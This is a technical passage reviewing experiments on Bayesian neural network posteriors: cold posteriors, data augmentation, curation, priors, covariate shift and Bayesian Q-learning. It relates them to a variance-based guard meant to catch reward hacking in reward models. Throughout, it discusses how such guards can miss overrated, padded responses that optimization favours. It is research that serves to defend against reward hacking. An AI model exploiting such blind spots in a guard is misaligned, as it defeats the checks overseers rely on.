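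Some statistical guarantees don't require a true model. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard guarantees become vacuous when their assumptions about the model fail, and the algorithms may then produce bad policies without warning. It recommends PAC-Bayes bounds as a fallback. These give an upper limit on a policy's expected loss, based on its performance on data and its distance from a prior. They hold even if the prior is wrong, although a bad prior makes them looser. A developer could train a policy with an uncertainty penalty and then use such a bound to decide whether to deploy it. But the bound applies only to situations like those in the data, and optimization tends to lead the policy into different ones.

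## Experiments on data augmentation and the cold posterior effect

Most experiments on Bayesian neural networks measure how well the average over the posterior predicts, while a reward guard relies on the posterior's spread. In 2020, researchers showed that the average often predicted better when they made the posterior much narrower than Bayes' rule makes it. Others disputed the cause through 2021. The cause matters for a guard because a smaller variance is justified if the data contain more information than the likelihood assumes, but may not be if narrowing the posterior only compensates for a bad prior.

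### Ordinary Bayes against a single network

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested two classifiers. One was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. They trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other was a CNN-LSTM, a small text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 20,000 reviews and tested it on 25,000. Every weight in both networks had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

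They used stochastic-gradient sampling and adapted its steps to each layer. They repeatedly shrank the step size towards zero and kept one set of weights at the end of each cycle. On CIFAR-10, 1,500 passes through the data gave 27 sets of weights, whose predictions they averaged. The baseline, a single network trained for 200 passes with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), classified 92.2% of the test images correctly.

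At $T=1$ the Bayesian average did worse than the single network trained with SGD. Below about $T=0.1$ its accuracy and cross-entropy both improved sharply. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better. Even at $T=0.0001$ the Bayesian average beat both the $T=1$ average and the SGD network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, including the prior.

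They also found that earlier papers had often cooled their posteriors without emphasizing it, in one case because of a coding mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

The sampler could have caused the cold posterior effect, since lowering $T$ would correct for a sampler that adds too much noise. Wenzel and colleagues therefore compared the momentum of the simulated weights with its known distribution. Of 132 groups of weights, 2 fell outside the 99% range, about as many as expected by chance. Without their two refinements to the sampler, 51 did. On tiny networks, with data generated from the prior itself, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both predicted best at $T=1$, as they should in theory. Drawing more samples would not have helped much. Extrapolating to an infinite number of samples at $T=1$ gives a cross-entropy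 of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than the cold posteriors.

The prior seemed a more likely cause of the cold posterior effect. A network drawn at random from it typically put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which doesn't reflect what anyone believes about photographs. The effect was also stronger in larger networks. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, so the evidence against the prior was indirect.

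The CIFAR-10 runs also used data augmentation, randomly flipping images left to right and shifting them by up to four pixels at each step. Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment without augmentation and without batch normalization, a technique that makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T\approx0.02$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, while the cross-entropies were practically equal, at 0.393 and 0.392. They called this slightly inconclusive and pointed to the film reviews, where the cold posterior effect had appeared without either technique.

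### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argued that the main fault was in the likelihood. CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. The resulting labels are more reliable than one person's opinion, but the usual likelihood treats them as equally reliable.

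Aitchison's simplified model has $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that one person chooses label $y$, then

$$P(\text{all choose }y\mid x,\theta)=p_\theta(y\mid x)^S.$$

Keeping an image only when all $S$ labellers agree is likelihood tempering with $T=1/S$. Suppose three people independently label an image, each calling it a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. All three say "cat" 51.2% of the time and "dog" 0.8% of the time. In the other 48% of cases they disagree, and the image is left out of the dataset.

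The discarded images also resolve a formal objection to raising the label probabilities to a power, which is that they no longer add up to 1. Wenzel and colleagues noted that an extra outcome could make up the difference, but they rejected this as un-Bayesian because the outcome could never occur. In Aitchison's model, this outcome occurs whenever the labellers disagree. A complete analysis would also need the discarded images, since they contain information about the boundaries between classes. Developers rarely have them, so the theory predicts the best temperature only roughly.

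In simulations with a known prior, the best temperature was 1 without curation and fell roughly as $1/S$ with it. Aitchison also tested real data from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each picture of a galaxy. One dataset had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other had the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Each was split into 2,500 galaxies for training and the rest for testing. Cooling cut both the error rate and the cross-entropy to about a third on the high-agreement set, but changed them by only about 20% on the random set. Both sets of runs used random rotations of the images, so augmentation may account for some of the effect that remained on the random set.

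A further test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The cold posterior effect was strong in networks trained on one label per image and very small in those trained on all 50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger whatever information they contain. Adding random errors to ordinary CIFAR-10 labels gave stronger evidence. As the noise increased, cooling stopped helping and then began to hurt, as expected if cooling helps because the labels are reliable.

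Aitchison did not claim that curation was the only cause, and warned that needing very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the prior or the sampler.

### A posterior computed at great expense

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to remove doubts about the sampler by running full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10 they used 40,960 training images, no augmentation and a prior variance of 1/5. Each sample required 70,248 passes through the data and took about an hour on 512 specialized processors. Three chains gave 720 samples after the early ones were dropped, and took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

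Even this does not guarantee an exact posterior. Some weights clearly had different distributions in different chains, but the predictions agreed much better. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard test of agreement between chains.

The table shows accuracy at $T=1$ on the normal test images and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

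| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Ordinary Bayesian inference could do well without cooling the posterior. On normal images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best accuracy and log-likelihood. On the film reviews, a shorter run reached 86.6% accuracy and an average log-likelihood of −0.311, and the main run again beat every baseline.

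Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst on corrupted images. Approximations that need less computation were more robust than the posterior they were supposed to approximate. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers, the one whose predictions were closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's scored 76.4% on corrupted images, while the plain version scored 78.8%. Good results on unfamiliar inputs may therefore come from errors in the approximation rather than from Bayesian averaging.

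Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network on handwritten digits. With heavy noise added to the test images, an SGD network got nearly 60% right, while a single posterior sample at $T=1$ got about 20%. They attribute the gap to individual samples fitting the training data less closely than an SGD solution does. Averaging samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. At $T=0.001$ the posterior was about as robust as SGD.

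They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. They tested both batch normalization and filter response normalization, which normalizes each image separately.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
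| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" concludes that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of data augmentation. In its experiments, cooling the posterior helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalization was used. But the best result in the table combines augmentation with cooling, so a developer who cares about accuracy would still choose both.

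### Testing the causes separately

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested three proposed causes of the cold posterior effect with the same sampling code. Two of them had also worked on the original finding. Most runs used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (about 73,000 training photographs of house numbers), at six temperatures between 0.001 and 1.

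On both full datasets, $T=1$ was close to the best temperature without augmentation, but cooling helped when augmentation was used. Augmentation is therefore sufficient to produce the cold posterior effect.

The cold posterior effect can occur without data augmentation. To vary the influence of the prior, Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN without augmentation. The log posterior includes the log prior once but a log-likelihood term for every image, so the prior has eight times as much weight relative to the data with 4,096 images as with 32,768. The effect appeared on the subsets and was stronger on smaller ones. They saw the same pattern on handwritten digits and film reviews, but almost no effect on subsets of CIFAR-10. They regard this as a strong indication that the prior is at fault, though the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the prior's flaws matter more for some datasets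 than for others.

In a toy problem, the data came from two overlapping clusters whose best dividing line is straight, and the network had one hidden layer of 20 units. The network's average boundary was more complicated at $T=1$ than at $T=0.01$, which hints that the Gaussian prior may give too much weight to complicated functions. Noci and colleagues also discuss other work in which heavier-tailed priors weakened the cold posterior effect in some networks.

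Their evidence on curation is mixed. They used a trained network as an artificial labeller, drew several labels for each SVHN image, and kept only the images whose labels all agreed. Cooling helped when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated only the training set. Their list of settings includes augmentation for these runs, so the experiment may not isolate curation as well as they say. The real SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets are also curated but showed no cold posterior effect without augmentation, so real curation alone seems too weak to explain the original result.

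They also reran the CIFAR-10H test. Ten labels per image removed the benefit of cooling, but five did not. Slightly softening a single label and counting it 50 times also removed the benefit, so the weight of the likelihood mattered in this test rather than the number of people who labeled each image. Both this rerun and Aitchison's original used augmentation, so the extra weight may have compensated for the augmentation.

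### Why augmentation breaks the likelihood

A likelihood has to be the probability of the observed labels under the model. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin, Aitchison and colleagues (2021) explain why the two common ways of handling augmented images do not meet this requirement.

One way is to count each altered copy $x'_a$ as a new observation, so that an image with $A$ copies contributes

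$$\sum_{a=1}^{A}\log p_\theta(y\mid x'_a).$$

This would be correct if a different person had labelled each copy independently, but one person labelled the original and the code reused that label. $A$ is also arbitrary, because a picture can be rotated by infinitely many angles, and as $A$ grows the prior loses all influence. Counting the copies as independent labels is the same mistake as treating the copied ratings in the quality-and-length example as 5,000 independent opinions.

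The more usual way is to replace each image with a new random version at every training step, while still counting it once. Over many steps, this amounts to averaging the log probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big].$$

Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and two versions of an image, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other. The average log probability is $\tfrac12(\log0.9+\log0.1)=\log0.3$ for both classes, so the implied probabilities add up to 0.6. If the network had given 0.5 for both versions, they would have added up to 1. The total depends on the weights, so no constant can correct it. This objective penalizes networks for treating two versions of an image differently, which may be useful but doesn't follow from applying Bayes' rule to the labels.

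Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm solves the problem:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p_\theta(y\mid x')\big].$$

In the example, each class now gets 0.5, and the total is 1 for every setting of the weights. One can also average the network's raw outputs, called logits, and convert the average to probabilities, which can give a very different answer. If the logits for two classes are $(10,-10)$ for one version and $(-1,1)$ for the other, averaging the logits gives the first class a probability of 99.99%, while averaging the probabilities gives it 56%.

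Nabarro and colleagues tested both methods with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, drawing 300 samples over 3,000 passes through the data. In one version, each image had a fixed set of eight augmentations, so they could compute the likelihood exactly. In the other, they drew eight augmentations at random from an unlimited set, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood that becomes exact as the number of augmentations drawn grows.

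Cooling still helped in three of the four combinations. The exception was averaging logits over a fixed set of alterations, which gave the worst predictions by a wide margin. Averaging probabilities over random alterations at $T=0.001$ gave the best result. The lack of a valid likelihood therefore can't be the only cause of the cold posterior effect.

Nabarro and colleagues reverse the argument of Izmailov and colleagues. Networks with augmentation predict better, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and they suggest that the absence of the effect without augmentation may be the artifact. This is a good reason to keep studying augmented networks, but better predictions don't show that a likelihood is right. A likelihood whose probabilities add up to 1 can still describe the labels badly. None of the four models includes curation, for example, and all use a prior over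 weights that may be poor. Nabarro and colleagues name these as the likely remaining causes of the effect.

### The disagreement over film reviews

The film-review result was important because the text network used no augmentation. If cooling really helped there, augmentation could not be the whole explanation.

Izmailov and colleagues challenged the cold posterior effect on the reviews by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, with 40 samples at each. They got the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T=1$. They also reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with its default settings and, at $T=1$, got an accuracy of 85.5% and a cross-entropy of 0.35, compared with published values of about 81% and 0.45.

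The rerun is the more damaging of the two because it suggests that the poor result at $T=1$ depended on details of the run, not on the posterior. The original comparison also favoured SGD. The SGD network overfitted, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any point in training. This choice doesn't affect their comparison between temperatures.

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result is less decisive than it appears, because the prior was different. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1, and Izmailov and colleagues used about 1/40. Full cooling multiplies the prior variance by $T$, so Wenzel and colleagues' posterior at $T=1/40$ also had an effective prior variance of 1/40. That temperature is within the range where they got their best results. The narrower prior may therefore have given Izmailov and colleagues part of the benefit of cooling even at $T=1$. However,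 they report that performance on the reviews was good over a wide range of prior variances.

The evidence suggests that ordinary Bayes can predict well on the full set of reviews, and the original experiment doesn't show that it needs cooling. But Noci and colleagues found the cold posterior effect on small subsets of the same reviews and on subsets of SVHN, so the claim that the effect can occur without augmentation no longer depends on the disputed result.

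### What the scores leave out

These studies all focused on accuracy and log-likelihood. Several also reported expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and Wenzel and colleagues added the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. These measures can disagree. Nabarro and colleagues note that log-likelihood heavily penalizes a model that gives an event a probability of 0.001% when it happens 0.1% of the time. Calibration error barely reflects this mistake, even though rare, confident mistakes are the ones that optimization selects for.

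These scores depend on posterior variance only through the average prediction. Suppose that in one case every posterior sample gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, and in another half of the samples give it 1.0 and the other half 0.4. The average is 0.7 in both cases, so accuracy, log-likelihood, Brier score and calibration error are the same. But the epistemic variance is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, and a guard would treat the two very differently. A temperature that gives the best possible score on all four measures can therefore still give the wrong variance.

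Izmailov and colleagues came closer to testing a guard against reward hacking when they measured how well a network trained on CIFAR-10 could recognize images from other datasets as unfamiliar. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, and 0.881 on images of house numbers. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both, and a specialized detector scored 0.882 and 0.991. The Bayesian average was therefore somewhat less confident on unfamiliar images. But confidence in the averaged prediction mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and Izmailov and colleagues did not check whether uncertainty was highest on the images that the network got most wrong.

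They also plotted the predictions of individual samples for eight test images. On some images, certain samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others near 0. A guard against reward hacking needs this kind of disagreement, but eight ordinary test images can't show whether it appears wherever errors are large.

### Choosing a temperature for a reward model

A developer who tunes a reward model's temperature on held-out comparisons may well end up with a cold posterior, particularly if the training data are augmented. At $T=0.001$, the best setting in the experiment by Nabarro and colleagues, full cooling under the Laplace approximation divides every standard deviation by about 32. Testing on altered inputs might not prevent the developer from choosing a cold posterior, because cooling also improved accuracy on noisy images in the handwritten-digit experiment.

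Whether the smaller variance is justified depends on why cooling helped. Curation is the best justification, but it only supports tempering the likelihood. If three annotators agreed on every comparison, the data should get more weight in the directions they cover. Full cooling would also shrink the variance in the other directions, without any evidence to support it.

Filtering for agreement also distorts the scores. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one response to another. Among comparisons on which three independent annotators agree, that response wins about 93% of the time, since $0.7^3/(0.7^3+0.3^3)\approx0.93$. A standard Bradley-Terry fit to the surviving comparisons gives that response a lead of about 2.5 instead of 0.85. Tempering doesn't correct this, because multiplying the log-likelihood by three doesn't move its maximum. The resulting reward model exaggerates the differences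 between responses and has a smaller variance. Correcting the lead requires a likelihood that accounts for the filtering.

If augmentation causes the cold posterior effect, the smaller variance is only as reliable as the developer's assumption that the augmentations don't affect the reward. If the prior causes it, cooling may improve predictions by suppressing functions the prior should have made unlikely, but it also narrows the prior in directions the data don't constrain.

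The data may barely constrain many directions in weight space. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, the posterior spread of most weights was very close to the prior spread. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy was insensitive to the prior variance over a wide range. This is reassuring for a classifier, but it means that a guard's good accuracy provides little evidence about its prior, even though the prior may determine much of the variance on unfamiliar responses.

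The networks in these experiments were small and learned from scratch to predict fixed classes. A reward model usually starts from a large pretrained language model, learns from pairwise preferences, and may have a posterior over only a few added weights. The best temperature for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to the best for a reward model. A more relevant test would be to compute the posterior at several temperatures, collect responses from an optimization run, and ask people who did not label the training data to judge them. The developer could then choose the temperature at which the standard deviation best identifies the responses that the reward model overrates.

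## Experiments on priors, distribution shift and reinforcement learning

Changing the temperature narrows or widens a posterior but does not change which functions the prior makes more probable. Several groups have therefore changed the prior. Most measured accuracy, as in the temperature experiments. Some also tested on inputs unlike the training data, where the prior has the most influence on posterior variance.

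### What a Gaussian prior on weights implies

Nobody has beliefs about a single weight in a large network, but one can judge a prior over the weights by drawing from it and looking at the functions that result. Wenzel and colleagues did this with ResNet-20, the image network from their temperature experiments, and a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They ran each drawn network on all the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged its predicted class probabilities. A single drawn network typically gave most of the probability to the same few classes, whatever the image. Averaged over 100 draws, however, the ten classes were almost equally probable, so a developer who checked only that average would have thought the prior neutral.

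Depth probably explains part of this. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a wide, fully connected network of such units without bias terms, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, across draws from the prior, between the signals that two inputs produce in one layer. In the next layer the correlation is

$$\rho'=\frac1\pi\Big[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big].$$

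Two unrelated inputs start with correlation $\rho=0$, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. A deep random network therefore gives similar outputs for very different inputs and tends to predict the same class for different images.

In a reward model, the same tendency would make $\sigma$ misleading. Suppose that under the prior every score has variance $v$ and any two scores have a correlation of 0.87. The difference between two scores then has variance $2v(1-0.87)=0.26v$, about an eighth of its value for independent scores. Most of the prior uncertainty concerns an offset shared by all responses, which doesn't affect their ranking. A guard could avoid this by computing the variance of the difference between each response's score and that of a fixed reference response.

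Rescaling the Gaussian did not help much. Priors scaled to the size of each layer also produced networks that favoured a few classes, and a prior variance of 0.001 gave poor predictions at every temperature. Wenzel and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, since a bad prior should do the most damage when data are scarce. As the data shrank, ordinary Bayes deteriorated faster than a single network on film reviews but more slowly on CIFAR-10, so the test was inconclusive.

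### Priors modelled on trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining trained networks. They trained them using SGD and a uniform prior so that no Gaussian assumption could shape the weights.

In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, large weights were much more common than under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted the weights better. In ResNet-20, the weights were heavy-tailed in the early layers but nearly Gaussian in the later ones. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to have similar values. This correlation was stronger in ResNet-20's later layers.

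They then used these patterns as priors. The heavy-tailed priors were the Laplace and Student-t distributions. A third prior was a Gaussian in which two weights of the same filter, $d$ pixels apart, have correlation $e^{-d}$, which is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for weights in opposite corners of a 3-by-3 filter. For each combination of prior, network and temperature, they ran five chains of stochastic-gradient sampling and kept 250 samples per chain.

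| Network and data | Priors that generally predicted best | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | Absent or reversed with heavy tails |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | Gaussian and correlated Gaussian | Present with both Gaussians, absent with heavy tails |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly stronger with correlations |

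The fully connected networks provide good evidence that a bad prior can cause the cold posterior effect, because a better prior removed the effect and improved predictions at $T=1$. The convolutional results suggest that the effect should not be used to rank priors. Heavy-tailed priors removed it because cooling made their predictions worse, but Gaussian priors, which still showed the effect, predicted better. The ResNet-20 runs used data augmentation, and the effect almost vanished without augmentation.

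Fortuin and colleagues also measured how well each network could detect unfamiliar images, which is closer to what a guard has to do. With Gaussian priors, cooling the fully connected networks improved their predictions but made detection worse on both datasets. Cooling also made detection worse in the small convolutional networks, but in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 it improved both prediction and detection. Heavy-tailed priors, which gave the best predictions in fully connected networks, left detection about the same for digits and made it worse for clothing. A developer who chooses a prior or a temperature by accuracy can therefore end up with a worse detector and be unable to tell from the accuracy.

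Heavy tails would also leave a variance-based guard unchanged in one important case, when a feature is always zero in training and its weight therefore keeps its prior. When the feature first appears, a Laplace prior gives the same $\sigma$ as a Gaussian prior with the same variance. The guard then depends on the size of the prior variance and the directions in which the prior puts it.

### Features that never vary in training

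In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when such features do appear. Their simplest example is a corner pixel that is black in every training image of handwritten digits. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes this pixel's weights to zero, so the pixel doesn't affect the network's output even if it lights up later. By contrast, each sample from a Bayesian posterior has random weights for this pixel.

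In a linear model these random weights would cancel on average, so only the variance of the prediction would rise, but in a ReLU network they don't cancel. Suppose 100 pixels never vary in training, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise with standard deviation 3 then reaches those pixels. Each unit in the first layer receives an extra random input with standard deviation $0.1\times3\times\sqrt{100}=3$. If the unit's usual input is zero, the ReLU sets the negative half to zero, and the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 1.2. Later layers process this increase as they would a real signal, so the averaged prediction changes too.

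Izmailov and colleagues report that a Bayesian ResNet-20 classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for a single network, although the Bayesian one was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images. They ran further tests on a fully connected digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference method.

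| Test images | Single network | Mean-field approximation | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

To check the mechanism, they added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. When they added the noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Very small training sets cause the same problem, because many features happen not to vary in them. With 50 training images, the single network reached 66.4% and the Bayesian average 53.4%. With 1,000, they performed equally well.

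Cooling to $T=0.01$ helped against noise but not much against other corruptions, and it made performance worse on some of them. Laplace and Student-t priors did not solve the problem either.

The approximations that do well on shifted images mostly do so by leaving out the posterior's spread, which is a problem for a guard against reward hacking. In the quality-and-length example, where better answers are always longer, an exact posterior with $\lambda=1$ gives the padded response a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 7.07. The best mean-field approximation has to treat the two weights as independent, so it gives each a variance of $1/5{,}001$ and the padded response a standard deviation of 0.14. An ensemble trained with the same penalty on large weights does even worse, because every member converges to the same weights, one half for quality and one half for length, and the members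 never disagree. All three methods give the same mean score, but a penalty of one standard deviation rejects the padded response only under the exact posterior.

Deeper layers can have this problem too. Izmailov and colleagues point out that if a hidden unit outputs zero on all the training data, its outgoing weights keep their prior. In a language model, such a unit might activate only on strange text of the sort that a long optimization run produces. Its outgoing weights, still random, would then raise $\sigma$ for that text, as a guard requires.

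### A prior that narrows where the data did not vary

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that removes the spread. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Their EmpCov prior gives each unit's first-layer weights the distribution

$$w\sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

with $\epsilon$ small. In a direction where the inputs vary a lot the prior is wide, and where they never vary its variance is only $\epsilon$. It uses the training inputs but not their labels.

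EmpCov improved accuracy on most kinds of shifted data. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy on digits with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with changes in brightness or fog, which shift all pixels the same way. Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior for these changes, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero.

EmpCov is risky as a guard because it assumes that a feature that never varied in training doesn't matter. In the quality-and-length example, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and a prior variance of 1 in the direction that the data cover, the padded response again has a mean of 5.00, but its standard deviation falls from 7.07 to 0.71. After a penalty of one standard deviation, it scores 4.29, while the honest response scores 0.99. The same assumption would have sent the Lavaland robot straight through the lava, because its training map had no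 lava.

Izmailov and colleagues show that when the prior has mean zero, the spread of a linear model's weights affects only the variance of its prediction, so it does not make the prediction itself less accurate. The same applies to the linearized Laplace approximation, whose mean is the output of the trained network. A developer who uses this approximation for a reward model can therefore keep a wide prior without the loss of accuracy seen with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

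Their experiments partly test whether EmpCov removes useful warnings. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had the best accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error of all the Bayesian variants, and it was about level with deep ensembles on the last two. If it had mostly removed justified doubt, log-likelihood and calibration should have suffered. Random noise doesn't change what a photograph shows, and with the ordinary Gaussian prior the network was often unsure about images that people could still recognize easily, so much of the uncertainty that EmpCov removed was probably unwarranted.

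Misleading features are closer to reward hacking, and EmpCov did worse on them. Izmailov and colleagues used a version of the digits in which ten added pixels encode the correct label during training but not at test time.

| Network | Prior | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian | 90.8% | −0.598 |
| Fully connected | EmpCov | 87.0% | −1.146 |
| Convolutional | Gaussian | 64.3% | −1.326 |
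| Convolutional | EmpCov | 64.4% | −1.450 |

In the convolutional network, accuracy was almost the same, but the probabilities were worse. This doesn't clearly prove that EmpCov removed a useful warning. The added pixels vary a lot in training, so EmpCov gives their weights more variance, and the posterior relies on them more heavily. The study also doesn't report epistemic variance separately, such as whether samples disagreed most on the images that the network got wrong. It therefore confirms that EmpCov can make misleading features more harmful, but doesn't show how many useful warnings it removes.

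Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite approach and let the prior depend on the new input. They argue that if a feature was constant in training and then changes, the new input is a reason for more doubt, even without a label. For two classes, their prior multiplies the plausibility of each weight setting by $p(1-p)$ for every training input and for the new one, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the first class. This factor is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, so it favours weights that give a probability near $\tfrac12$ on the new input.

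Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration under distribution shift than existing methods on synthetic and real data. It is less clear whether a reward guard would benefit, because the extra doubt can appear as predictions closer to 50% instead of as disagreement between posterior samples. Their method learns to anticipate shifts from small random subsets of the training data. If quality equals length in every training example, it also does in every subset, so the method can't learn from the subsets what happens when the two differ.

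### Agents that explore using their own uncertainty

*Priors Matter*, by van der Vaart and colleagues, is the nearest test in which an agent's behaviour depends on the spread of the posterior and not only on its average. Their agents use Q-learning, in which a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, it computes the temporal-difference error, which in its simplest form is

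$$\delta=Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Bayesian versions usually treat $\delta$ as Gaussian noise, which supplies a likelihood, and put a Gaussian prior on the weights. The agent draws one network from the posterior, follows its preferred actions for a while, and then draws another. A wide posterior makes it try more things.

Van der Vaart and colleagues ran ten sampling chains in parallel and tested temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They tuned the settings for $T=1$ on one game, Breakout, and used 50 random seeds. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout. They used no data augmentation, so it can't explain the higher scores.

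They also used Deep Sea, a test of exploration. The agent descends a square grid and has to move right at every step to find the one large reward, so random play almost never succeeds on a large grid. After 200,000 episodes, agents at $T=0$ had solved the task more often than agents using the ordinary posterior, although one would expect a wide posterior to help.

At $T=0$ each chain settles on its own most probable weights, but the agent still switches between ten networks that may disagree. This result suggests that the differences between separately trained networks were more useful than the spread that the Gaussian prior and likelihood produced. It doesn't show that uncertainty is useless for exploration.

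The tuning weakens the evidence against Gaussian assumptions as such. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\tau$ that of the prior, a cold posterior has the negative logarithm

$$\frac1T\left(\sum\frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}+\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right)+\text{const}.$$

The cold posterior at temperature $T$ is also the ordinary posterior for standard deviations $s\sqrt T$ and $\tau\sqrt T$. The search on Breakout chose $s=0.56$ and $\tau=1.68$, so the cold posterior at $T=0.01$ is an ordinary one with $s=0.056$ and $\tau=0.168$. Both values were inside the ranges searched. Either the 90 trials missed a better setting, or the sampler behaves differently at two settings that define the same posterior.

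#### Checking the Gaussian assumptions

Van der Vaart and colleagues also checked the assumptions directly by training ordinary agents on 18 tasks and pooling the second-layer weights. As in the image classifiers, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better.

To test the likelihood, they collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors from trained agents in each of 19 environments. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected both the normal and the logistic distribution in every environment. With so many errors, the test can detect gaps of about one percentage point, so rejection alone doesn't mean that the mismatch matters. The plots are more convincing because they show that the shape of the errors differed greatly between environments, even after rescaling to the same mean and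 spread. A single likelihood is therefore unlikely to suit them all.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that the errors are Gaussian. In a deterministic game with a deterministic policy, the errors contain no randomness. Successive Q-values are also sums over mostly the same future rewards, whereas the usual argument from the central limit theorem treats rewards at different times as independent.

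#### Better priors and worse likelihoods

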